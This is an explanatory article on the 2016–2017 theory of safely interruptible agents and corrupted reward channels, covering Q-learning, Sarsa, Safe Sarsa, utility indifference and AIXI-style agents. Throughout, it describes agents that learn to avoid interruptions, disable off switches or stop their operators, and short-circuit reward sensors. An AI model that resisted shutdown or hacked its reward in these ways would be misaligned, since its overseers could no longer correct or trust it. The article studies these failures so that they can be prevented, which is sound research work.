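# Safe interruptibility and corrupted reward channels: the DeepMind-affiliated theory of 2016 and 2017

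## Learning from reward, and why supervision can distort it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward that scores the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever has scored well. People supply the reward, either directly or through a sensor or a scoring program, and they interrupt the agent when it is about to do damage. Both can distort what the agent learns. In 2016 Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how to build agents that do not learn to resist or invite interruption. In 2017 Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked how well an agent can do when the reward it receives differs from the one its designers intended.

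### States, policies and value

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In the standard account, given in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It specifies the states, the actions, the probability of each next state and the reward for each move, and assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, a state must therefore contain everything needed to predict the next state and reward.

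Orseau and Armstrong's example is a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes, or go outside and carry boxes in, which is the more important job. Sorting earns 0.6, going outside earns 0, and carrying a box earns 1. To simplify the arithmetic, we can assume that a robot outside can either keep carrying boxes or walk back inside for no reward. This gives a complete MDP with two states and two actions in each.

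To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole future of rewards. The standard choice is the discounted sum

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less and the sum stays finite. The value of a policy in a state is the expected discounted sum from there on. With γ = 0.9, a robot that sorts for ever has a value of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. A robot that is already outside and carries for ever has a value of 10. From inside it must first spend a step walking out, so the plan "go out and carry" is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The best policy is to go out. (A more short-sighted robot would disagree: at any γ below 0.6, sorting wins.)

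Now suppose that it rains on half of the steps the robot spends outside, and that each time the operator has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. Sorting is still worth 6, but going out to carry until the first interruption and sorting from then on is now worth about 5.2, and going out again after every interruption is worth only about 3.1. A robot that maximises reward in this altered task will therefore stay indoors. The operator only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the robot now leaves the important job undone. In a harsher version of the example, the robot finds that it can keep its reward by disabling the off switch.

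The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford gave another example when it announced the result. Handlers training a Mars rover on Earth switch it off and carry it back to the start whenever it strays out of bounds. Nobody will do that on Mars, so the rover should not learn to rely on it. Armstrong warned in the same announcement that trying to fix this by deleting the interrupted stretches from the training data changes the agent's behaviour "in unfortunate ways". This could happen because operators do not step in at random. If they step in when a robot nears a cliff, the remaining data include only the approaches that went well.

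### Two rules that differ in one term

The sums above assumed that someone knows the MDP. A learning agent usually does not, and has to estimate values from experience. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, do this by keeping a table with one entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, an estimate of the value of taking that action there and behaving sensibly afterwards. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. Q-learning then makes the change

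$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

and Sarsa makes the change

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\,\big], \quad a' = \text{the action actually taken in } s'.$$

Both rules move the old entry towards a new estimate by a fraction α, called the learning rate. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of an action in the next state. The rules differ only in which action they use. Q-learning uses the action with the highest value in the table, whether or not the agent goes on to take it. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes. Its name comes from the data it needs: s, a, r, s′, a′.

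So Q-learning can follow one policy while learning the value of another, which makes it *off-policy*. Sarsa is *on-policy* because it learns the value of the policy it follows. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a separate overview, makes the same distinction. The difference matters even without interruptions, because learning agents have to experiment, usually by taking the action that looks best most of the time and a random one now and then. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning gives the example of a walk along a cliff. Q-learning settles on the path along the edge, which is best for a walker who never slips. Sarsa settles on a more cautious path further in, because its values include the random steps that sometimes send it over.

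The same prudence becomes a fault when an operator can override the robot. In the warehouse example, suppose the table already holds the right values: 9 for going out, 10 for carrying once outside, and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for walking back in. The robot steps outside, and the operator makes it walk straight back. With a learning rate of 0.1, Q-learning computes 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 10) = 9, so the value for going out doesn't change. Sarsa computes 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 8.1), which is about 8.83, so the override has made going out slightly less attractive. If the operator keeps overriding half of the robot's steps outside, Sarsa's value for going out ends up near 5.2, below the 6 for sorting, and the robot stays in.

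Q-learning avoids this distortion only if the table records the override as the robot's own action, "walked back in". If the table instead records "tried to carry a box, ended up inside with no reward", it treats the interruption as a result of carrying, and Q-learning will also arrive at 5.2. Orseau and Armstrong therefore define an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour that leaves its observations alone. Whether Q-learning still finds the right values when the overrides continue forever requires a proof, since an agent that people keep stopping may never get to try everything.

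### When the reward itself is wrong

Interruptions enter the update through the next action. The reward term, r, can fail in a different way, which affects Q-learning and Sarsa equally. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that finds that it gets the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, because this short-circuits its reward sensor or overflows a buffer. They distinguish the *true reward*, which the designers intend, from the *observed reward*, which the agent receives. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, housework earns 0.8 per step, and γ is still 0.9. Housework is then worth 8 by either measure, while standing in the shower is worth 10 in observed reward and, if it cleans nothing, 0 in true reward. Both update rules use only the observed reward, so a robot that learns well will learn to stand in the shower, and a better learner will do so sooner.

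Ordinary noise does much less harm. If a sensor reads too high as often as too low, the errors average out over many visits, and methods that can handle random rewards can handle this noise too. But the shower sensor is wrong in the same direction every time, and the agent learns about the shower's reward only by standing in the shower, so more experience confirms the false reading.

The two papers start from opposite assumptions about the reward. Orseau and Armstrong suppose that the operator has written a correct reward function, and ask whether interventions will still distort what the agent learns. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward the agent observes may be wrong. Neither result covers the other's problem, so a safely interruptible robot could still learn to stay in the shower because water makes its reward sensor read too high.

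### Who did the work

Laurent Orseau was a research scientist at Google DeepMind in London. Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and was also a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. They presented their paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in New York in June 2016. MIRI announced it as a new approach to *corrigibility*, an agent's disposition to accept, and not to undermine, correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it.

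Only Orseau is named on both papers. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, then at the Australian National University, wrote the second with Victoria Krakovna, Orseau and Shane Legg, then at DeepMind. The shorter conference version, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), includes a footnote with a request that readers recognise Hutter as fourth author.

Both papers draw on Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), which describes AIXI, an ideal agent that can in principle learn the regularities of any computable world but that no computer could run. They take from this theory their general notion of an agent as a rule that maps the whole history of past actions and observations to the next action. An MDP is the special case in which the latest state is enough. Concern about reward also predates the two papers. Everitt and colleagues cite a page on reward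 hacking in Hutter's book, and both papers cite 2011 work by Mark Ring and Orseau on agents that delude themselves about their own reward.

### Paying an agent not to care

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, described an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person ready to destroy it with a detonator at the first hint of defection. A clever AI will deal with the detonator, or the person, before it defects. Making the AI believe that the detonator's button will never work might prevent this, but Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, later argued that "the button will never be pushed" is hard to define and that planting false beliefs in a powerful system has unpredictable effects. Armstrong's approach was to change the AI's values instead of its beliefs.

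The adjustment needs a chance event X that decides whether the shutdown signal gets through. Take all the possible worlds that share one history up to that moment. Let U₁ be the AI's expected utility across those in which the signal gets through, and U₀ its expected utility across those in which it fails. Now replace the utility u of each world in which the signal gets through by

$$u - U_1 + U_0.$$

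The average over those worlds was U₁, so it becomes U₁ − U₁ + U₀ = U₀, exactly what the AI expects if the signal fails. The AI therefore gains nothing by making X more or less likely. In the warehouse, a robot that may go on carrying expects 10, and one that the operator sends inside just this once expects 8.1, so an extra reward of 1.9 at the moment of interruption makes up the difference. The method is attractive because it works on any utility function u that the designers can edit, even if nobody understands it.

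Armstrong's 2015 paper extended the trick from shutdown to a change of goals. When the agent switches from utility function u to v, it receives the reward it expected under u and forfeits the reward it now expects under v. It therefore pursues only u before the switch and only v afterwards, and has no reason to hurry or block the switch. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, show what can happen without such a correction. Their robot gives wristbands to concert-goers who look old enough to drink, and later earns reward by serving drinks to people with wristbands. If it maximises total reward, it gives everyone a wristband, because doing so has an expected reward of 0.99 per customer, compared with about 0.50 for sorting customers by age. A corrective reward between the two stages cancels what the robot would gain from the extra wristbands,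 so it goes back to judging by age.

Indifference has odd consequences, though, and *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Armstrong, 2015) works out some of them. When the button is pressed, the agent receives the utility it expects given that nobody presses it, so it plans as though nobody ever will. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if tails. Watching the coin has an expected utility of 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the agent also receives 10 after tails. So it builds the arm. The agent also won't give up any utility to make sure that machines it builds obey the button. Armstrong conceded that an indifferent AI has no incentive to press the button but may dismantle it for parts.

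*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive form of compensation, in which the robot is rewarded only for what it would expect once it has already reached the state with the button. Such a robot may still have reason to avoid that state. Someone also has to calculate the compensation, and Soares and colleagues observe that the designers may not know the relevant expectations when they build the agent, and that these can vary widely while it runs. This is a serious obstacle for an agent that is still learning the values in its table.

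Orseau and Armstrong present their work as the next step after these compensatory rewards, which dealt with the bias from a single interruption. They wanted people to be able to interrupt an agent repeatedly while it learned. Armstrong and O'Rourke still classify the result as a form of indifference, in which the policy changes and the reward stays the same. The operator overrides the agent's actions for a while without adding a compensatory reward. Safe interruptibility then depends on whether the learning rule can keep the forced actions out of its estimate of what is best.

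## The proof that some algorithms do not learn from being interrupted

Orseau and Armstrong's proof depends on defining an interruption as a change only in the robot's behaviour. During an interruption, a different policy selects the robot's actions, but the robot still receives the ordinary reward for what it physically does.

The transition probabilities and rewards of the MDP therefore stay the same. Each press of the button changes the robot's behaviour, but no matter how many times the operator presses it, carrying a box still earns 1 and leaves the robot outside. The best policy for the uninterrupted task does not change, and every step the robot takes, whether chosen or forced, is valid evidence about that task.

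*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, which Orseau and Armstrong cite, gives a small counterexample that supports Armstrong's warning against deleting the interrupted stretches. At the start of each episode, an agent chooses between action a, worth γ/3, and action b, worth γ/2. Action a leads at random either to a good state or to one where the operator always interrupts. If the designers delete every interrupted episode, the only episodes left with a are those that reached the good state, so the estimate for a rises to 2γ/3. The agent then prefers a, even though it is worth less and leads to more interruptions. The error remains with more data, and also if the operator interrupts with a constant probability slightly below 1.

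### The interruption scheme

Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruption with three components. The *initiation function* I maps the history so far to a number between 0 and 1, which is 1 when the robot should be interrupted and 0 when it shouldn't. It might return 1 when a sensor detects that the robot is at the edge of a cliff, or when the operator sends a signal by remote control. The designers fix these triggers in advance, so a passer-by cannot stop the robot. The *interruption policy* π^INT chooses the robot's actions during an interruption, such as moving away from the cliff or stopping all motion. Finally, a sequence of numbers θ_t between 0 and 1 caps the probability of an interruption at each step t.

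Call the agent's own policy π the *base policy*. After a history h, the interrupted agent takes action a with probability

$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a\mid h)=\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid h)+\big(1-\theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a\mid h).$$

This is a new weighted coin toss between two policies at every step. Suppose I is 1 whenever it rains on the robot, the interruption policy is "walk inside", and θ_t is 0.9. When it rains, the override makes the robot walk inside nine times out of ten, and otherwise the robot follows the base policy. For MDPs, Orseau and Armstrong let I and π^INT depend only on the current state. This assumption shortens the proofs, and most of the results hold without it.

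θ is the probability that the agent complies once somebody has pressed the button, not the probability that somebody presses it, and it is part of the agent's program. At θ = 0.9 the robot ignores one press in ten, whereas an emergency stop is normally expected to work every time.

The override has to fail now and then so that the robot can explore. If it always succeeded the moment the robot stepped outside, the robot would never carry a box, its table entry for carrying would keep its initial value, and no learning rule could discover that carrying is worth 10. But a robot with θ = 0 would learn without distortion only because it never obeys the override. Orseau and Armstrong rule out this case by requiring θ_t to rise to 1 in the limit.

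Newspapers reported the result as Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) object in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that adding a kill switch is not technically challenging, and that the hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid the switch.

### What counts as safe

The *optimal policy* collects the most reward in a world without interruptions, while the *int-optimal policy* is the base policy that collects the most reward given that the interruptions will continue. Ordinary reward maximisation leads to the int-optimal policy, which in the rainy warehouse means staying indoors. Orseau and Armstrong want the base policy to approach the optimal policy instead. In MIRI's paraphrase, an agent that has been interrupted should still act as though it will never be interrupted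 again.

To make this exact, let an agent with base policy π act under interruptions until time t, which produces a history h. From that point, imagine two futures in which nobody interrupts again. In one the agent switches to the optimal policy π*, and in the other it carries on with π. The difference in value is

$$\Delta_t = V^{\pi^*}(h) - V^{\pi}(h).$$

If Δ_t tends to 0 with probability 1, the base policy is safely interruptible in the strong sense. If only the running average of Δ_1, …, Δ_t tends to 0, it is safely interruptible in the weak sense. The weak version exists for agents that must keep exploring forever and so still perform badly at times, though ever more rarely. Both versions require that, for every initiation function and interruption policy, there is some sequence θ_t rising to 1 for which the limit holds.

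Both futures start from the history that the interrupted agent produced. In a general environment, an agent can make mistakes it cannot undo, so comparing it with an agent that never made them would measure luck as well as learning.

The definition concerns the reward the agent would receive if the interruptions stopped. While they continue, the agent may receive much less than it could, and Orseau and Armstrong accept this loss. The definition also applies only in the limit, so an agent that satisfies it may still be strongly biased against the operator after a million steps. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a later paper on human override, therefore describes the guarantee as asymptotic and specific to certain algorithms, not a general property of deployed agents.

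An agent that already follows the optimal policy is trivially safely interruptible under any scheme, because its gap is zero at every step. Designers could therefore let a robot learn undisturbed and add the override afterwards. Orseau and Armstrong prove this in one line but do not pursue it, because they want operators to be able to step in while the agent is still learning, when it most needs supervision.

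### Two states and a discount of one half

A small MDP shows that the int-optimal policy fails the definition. In state 1, action a earns a reward of 1 and moves the agent to state 2, while action b earns 0.9 and keeps it in state 1. In state 2, action a earns 1 and action b earns 0. The operator interrupts only in state 2, by forcing action b, and the override succeeds with probability θ. The discount factor is 0.5.

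Without interruptions, an agent that always takes action *a* receives a reward of 1 at every step, for a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. An agent that stays in state 1 and repeats action *b* gets 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Always taking *a* is therefore better by 0.2.

Now let the operator interrupt. An agent that starts in state 1 and takes a earns 1 for certain, because no interruption happens there. On its second step it is in state 2, where it earns 1 with probability 1 − θ and 0 with probability θ. Suppose, generously, that it earns the maximum of 1 on every step after that. Then its value is at most

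$$1 + 0.5\,(1-\theta) + \frac{0.5^2}{1-0.5} = 2 - 0.5\,\theta.$$

At θ = 0.5 this ceiling is 1.75, and it falls towards 1.5 as θ approaches 1. (Orseau and Armstrong put the true value strictly below 1.75 for any θ of at least 0.5.) Repeating b in state 1 is still worth 1.8, because an agent that stays out of state 2 is never interrupted. The int-optimal policy is therefore to stay in state 1.

If the interruptions stopped for good, that agent would keep repeating b and forgo 0.2 in value at every step. Since θ_t must rise to 1, it eventually stays above 0.5, after which this gap in value is always 0.2. The average gap therefore tends to 0.2, so the int-optimal policy is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense.

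In the example, an agent that includes interruptions in its estimate of future reward can avoid them just by staying away from the place where the operator can act. A difference of 0.1 in reward per step is enough to make this worthwhile. The example contains no off switch for the agent to disable.

### Q-learning and the best next action

Orseau and Armstrong's main positive theorem is that, under conditions on exploration and learning rates, the base policy of a Q-learning agent is safely interruptible in the strong sense. Most of the proof is the classical argument that Q-learning converges to the right values. They add an account of where interruptions enter that argument.

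The right values are the ones that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big],$$

where the expectation runs over the next state s′. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. Orseau and Armstrong's Lemma 13 prints this equation without the γ. That must be a slip, since the γ is present in the paper by Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, on which the lemma rests, and the argument needs it.

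The proof needs γ because without it, repeated passes through the equation might never shrink the difference between two tables of action values. If the entries of any two tables differ by at most d, their largest entries in any next state also differ by at most d. The right-hand side of the equation uses the same rewards and next-state probabilities for both tables and multiplies the next-state values by γ, so the two new tables differ by at most γd. With γ = 0.5, each pass at least halves the largest difference. Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction, and it follows that exactly one table solves the equation and that repeated passes lead to it from any starting point.

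A learning agent cannot carry out a full pass because it doesn't know the probabilities. Each step of experience gives it one noisy sample, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), of the right-hand side for one entry, and Q-learning moves that entry slightly towards the sample. A standard result on random iterative processes guarantees that these updates still converge to Q*, as long as every entry gets enough of them and the noise averages out.

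The environment produces the sample's reward and next state in the same way whether the base policy or the operator chose action a in state s. The sample also contains a maximum over all the actions in s′, which does not depend on what the agent does next, whether or not it is interrupted. θ, I and π^INT do not appear in the equation, and they affect only which entries the agent updates and how often. El Mhamdi and colleagues, who extend the theory to several agents learning at once, call a learning rule with this property *neutral*.

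In the two-state example, both states are worth 2 under the optimal policy, so Q* gives action a in state 1 the value 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and action b the value 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. The value of b is higher than the earlier 1.8 because it assumes that the agent takes b once and then behaves optimally. If an operator keeps forcing b in state 2, the agent's estimate for that action settles at 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is also the correct value of taking b once and then behaving optimally. The estimate for a in state 2 stays at 2. The update for state 1 uses the larger of these two estimates, so the interruptions do not affect it.

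Once the table is right, the action with the highest entry is optimal. The base policy takes that action except when it explores, and its exploration rate goes to zero. The base policy therefore becomes optimal in the limit, and the gap Δ_t goes to zero.

### The conditions

The theorem needs all of the following:

- The MDP has finitely many states and actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time. (The technical term is *communicating*.)
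- Rewards lie between fixed bounds.
- For every state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.
- The agent, with the interruptions in force, visits every state and tries every action there infinitely often.
- The base policy becomes greedy in the limit, which means that its rate of random exploration falls to zero.
- The compliance probability θ_t rises to 1 in every state.

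The condition on learning rates ensures that an entry can correct its early errors and then settle. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) uses the rate 1/n for the nth update of an entry. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the entry can always move far enough to correct a bad start. The sum of the squares, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, is about 1.64, so the noise dies out. With a constant rate of 0.1, the entry would keep fluctuating forever. A rate of 1/n² would shrink too fast for the entry to correct its early errors.

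Singh and colleagues call an agent "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" (GLIE) if it explores less and less but never stops exploring. Interruptions interfere with the infinite exploration, so Orseau and Armstrong adapt the condition to *int-GLIE*, which requires the base policy to become greedy and the interrupted agent, the one that acts in the world, to keep trying every action.

Consider an action that the operator always blocks and that currently looks bad to the agent. The agent tries it only when the override fails, which has a probability of at least 1 − θ, and when exploration happens to pick that action out of m possibilities, which has a probability of at least ε/m if ε is the exploration rate. So on each visit to the state, the chance that the agent tries the action is at least

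$$\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\theta)}{m}.$$

By an extension of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard tool of probability theory, the agent tries the action infinitely often if these chances add up to infinity over all its visits. Singh and colleagues show that without interruptions an exploration rate of c/n on the nth visit will do, for a constant c between 0 and 1, because the sum of 1/n still diverges, though only just. With interruptions there are two shrinking factors, and they have to share that allowance. Orseau and Armstrong split it evenly and set

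$$\varepsilon = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \theta = 1 - \frac{c'}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where n counts the agent's visits to the state in question and the constants c and c′ are greater than 0 and at most 1. The product of the two factors is then cc′/n, whose sum diverges. With both constants at 1, the agent explores on 10% of its free choices and obeys 90% of presses at its hundredth visit to a state. By the ten-thousandth visit the figures are 1% and 99%. A designer who wanted faster obedience might try θ = 1 − c′/n with the same exploration rate. The product would then shrink like 1/n^1.5, which has a finite sum, and the guarantee would be gone.

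Their alternative schedule goes by the clock and ignores visits:

$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{c}{\log t}, \qquad \theta_t = 1 - \frac{c'}{\log t}.$$

To prove that this schedule works, Orseau and Armstrong put a lower bound on the chance that a run of uninterrupted exploratory moves takes the agent to any given state, where it then tries any given action. The bound is a fixed power of 1/log t. Every such power shrinks more slowly than 1/t, so the chances again add up to infinity. The agent approaches full obedience slowly, and with c′ = 1 it still ignores about 7% of presses after a million steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues, who use similar schedules, explain that such slow rates guard against an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that designers could use faster ones in practice. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

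Proofs of this type often contain small errors, and the missing γ is a minor one. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, lists several published convergence proofs with gaps, including one whose erratum withdraws a main result. To avoid such gaps, Zhang verifies the convergence of Q-learning in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Zhang's theorem assumes that the agent draws its actions from one fixed policy. It therefore covers a robot that acts at random under an operator whose overrides succeed with a fixed probability below 1, provided that the robot's movements don't fall into a regular cycle. It doesn't cover the 2016 theorem, in which both exploration and compliance change as the agent learns. Zhang lists Q-learning with a changing policy among the harder cases still to be formalised.

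### Sarsa and its repair

Singh and colleagues had shown that Sarsa, although it learns on-policy, reaches the same values as Q-learning if exploration fades out, and their proof makes it easy to see what interruptions do. They write Sarsa's sample as Q-learning's sample plus a correction,

$$\gamma\,\Big[Q(s',a') - \max_{b} Q(s',b)\Big].$$

The correction is zero when the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value and negative when it takes a worse one. It can reverse a close decision. In one of their examples, with γ = 0.9, two actions are worth 75.8 and 74.9 to an agent that never explores, but 58.6 and 58.8 to an agent that explores half the time. As exploration fades, however, the agent takes inferior actions less often, the average correction tends to zero, and Sarsa converges to Q*.

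Interruptions move in the opposite direction. As θ rises to 1 they become more reliable, so in any state where the operator forces an inferior action the correction persists. Orseau and Armstrong show that the values Sarsa settles on solve a different equation:

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\theta I(s')\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi^{\text{INT}}}\,Q_\theta(s',a') + \big(1-\theta I(s')\big)\max_{a'} Q_\theta(s',a')\Big].$$

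With θ = 0 this is the Bellman optimality equation. With θ near 1, the value of any state where the operator steps in is almost entirely the value of the action the operator imposes. The right-hand side is again a contraction, apart from noise that disappears as exploration does. Sarsa therefore converges to values that include the effects of interruptions.

In the two-state example, no entry can exceed 2, so as θ approaches 1 the entry for the forced action b in state 2 is at most 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The entry for a in state 1 is then at most 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, whereas the entry for b in state 1 is at least 1.8. Sarsa's base policy therefore ends up repeating b, with the same permanent gap of 0.2 as before. Orseau and Armstrong conclude that Sarsa is not safely interruptible, even in the weak sense.

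The repair changes one line. Their variant, Safe Sarsa, makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\big], \quad a' \text{ drawn from the base policy in } s'.$$

Sarsa updates its values using the action the agent takes next, while Safe Sarsa uses an action drawn from the base policy, whether or not the agent goes on to take it. In the warehouse, Sarsa lowered the value of going out because it used the 8.1 for the forced walk back in. Safe Sarsa would usually draw "carry a box", with its value of 10, and leave the value of going out at 9. It would occasionally draw an exploratory action with a lower value, but those draws die out as exploration fades. The equation for Safe Sarsa's values does not contain θ, and its base policy is safely interruptible in the strong sense under the same conditions as for Q-learning.

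Safe Sarsa doesn't need information about when an interruption is under way, because it can draw the imagined action at every step. Like Q-learning, it still needs a correct record of the action the agent actually performed.

Langlois and Everitt later extended both positive results beyond interruptions. In their model, any rule can override the policy's choice of action, including one in which a supervisor inspects the whole policy before deciding whether to let the agent proceed. Q-learning still converges to the optimal values of the unmodified MDP, and so does their "virtual Sarsa", which makes the same substitution as Safe Sarsa. The earlier results relied on schedules to ensure enough exploration, but no schedule can ensure that the agent tries everything under an arbitrary rule, so Langlois and Everitt have to assume that it does. Ordinary Sarsa does worse in their setting than in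 Orseau and Armstrong's, because its equation may have no solution when the override depends on the policy.

In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether every other learning algorithm could easily be made safely interruptible, and named policy search, which adjusts the policy directly, as a doubtful case. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) classed off-policy methods such as Q-learning as safe, and on-policy methods such as Sarsa and policy gradient (a form of policy search) as unsafe unless modified. Langlois and Everitt have since rejected that division, partly because virtual Sarsa is itself on-policy.

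## The proof for an ideal agent in any computable world

The theorems about Q-learning and Safe Sarsa cover tasks with finitely many states, in which the agent can always return to earlier states. Few real environments meet these conditions, so Orseau and Armstrong also consider an agent with unlimited computing power that learns to act well in every deterministic world a computer could simulate. They prove that designers can make even this agent safely interruptible, and they present the theorem as a counterexample to a well-known argument that very capable machines will resist shutdown.

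### The argument that capable agents resist shutdown

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2013) illustrates the argument with a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. A robot without power wins no games, so a robot that maximises expected utility will try to keep its plug in. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it will look for a way to stop the roboticist permanently.

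Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 per step while it plays, γ is 0.9, and the roboticist is about to unplug it for good. If it plays on, it gets 1 and then nothing. If it spends one step disabling the plug, it gets 0 now but can then play forever, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot doesn't need to value survival for its own sake to prefer disabling the plug. Omohundro (2016) mentions exceptions to this argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off, but considers them irrelevant to most real systems.

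In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a general form, which he calls the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Self-preservation is one of these goals, because an agent that still exists later can often still work toward its final goal.

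Some philosophers have since questioned how widely this holds. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that an agent may have many final goals, and that what serves one need not serve the whole set. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers agents with randomly selected desires and finds partial support for Bostrom, because rational choice is biased towards preserving one's desires and towards options that leave less to chance. These replies are about which goals lead to self-preservation, whereas Orseau and Armstrong leave the goal alone and change how the agent learns and plans.

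### Why AIXI would not do

The obvious candidate for an agent of unlimited ability is Hutter's AIXI. It starts with every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives each a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. An environment that needs ten more bits starts with about a thousandth of the weight. These starting weights are AIXI's *prior*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* explains, such an agent narrows down the possible environments as its observations come in. After a history h, AIXI follows the policy π that maximises

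$$\sum_{\nu} w_\nu(h)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h),$$

where w_ν(h) is the current weight of environment ν and V is the value of the policy there. Hutter's own account, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, derives this from ordinary planning in a known world, by putting the weighted mixture where the true probabilities would go.

AIXI explores only when it expects exploring to bring more reward, so it can keep choosing the worse option forever. In the warehouse, sorting forever is worth 6 and going out to carry boxes is worth 9. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of one half to a world in which stepping outside means no reward ever again. Going out then has an expected value of only 4.5, so the robot sorts. Sorting looks the same in both worlds, so the probability stays at one half and the robot keeps sorting.

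*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls an extreme version of this the *dogmatic prior*. For any computable policy, there is a dogmatic prior that makes AIXI stick to it as long as the policy's expected reward doesn't fall too close to zero. A perverse choice of programming language is enough to produce such a prior, because the length of the shortest program depends on the language.

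A better language would not fully solve the problem. Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) proved that AIXI can be suboptimal, and extended the result to any fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) explains that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. It therefore isn't even weakly asymptotically optimal, which would require the average gap between its value and the best possible value to tend to zero.

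AIXI is not safely interruptible because it is not asymptotically optimal. Safe interruptibility has to hold for every initiation function, including one that never calls for an interruption, and in that case the definition reduces to asymptotic optimality. Extra exploration can help, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights and acts as if that environment were the real one.

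### An agent that never stops exploring

Orseau and Armstrong chose a different agent, which Lattimore and Hutter designed in 2011. It works from a numbered list of all deterministic computable environments. In a deterministic environment, the same actions always produce the same observations, so a single wrong prediction eliminates a model. The agent finds the first model on the list that fits everything it has seen and follows the best policy for that model. At each step t, it also starts a burst of log t random actions with probability 1/t.

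The agent only moves down the list. It can't pass the true environment, which never makes a wrong prediction, so it settles on one model after finitely many changes. That model may still be wrong about things the agent has never tried, and the bursts are meant to expose such errors.

Single random steps would not be enough. Suppose that pressing "up" always gives a reward of ½, while pressing "down" gives 0 until the agent has pressed it many times in a row, and 1 from then on. An agent that tries "down" only once in a while will always get 0 from it. The bursts have to keep growing because the agent doesn't know how long a run it needs.

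Lattimore and Hutter proved that, with a constant discount factor, this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1. They also proved that no policy that picks one definite action after each history can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all these environments. In a world where "down" never leads to reward, such a policy would eventually have to stop making long runs of "down". It would then miss the reward in another world that looks identical until the agent completes a long enough run.

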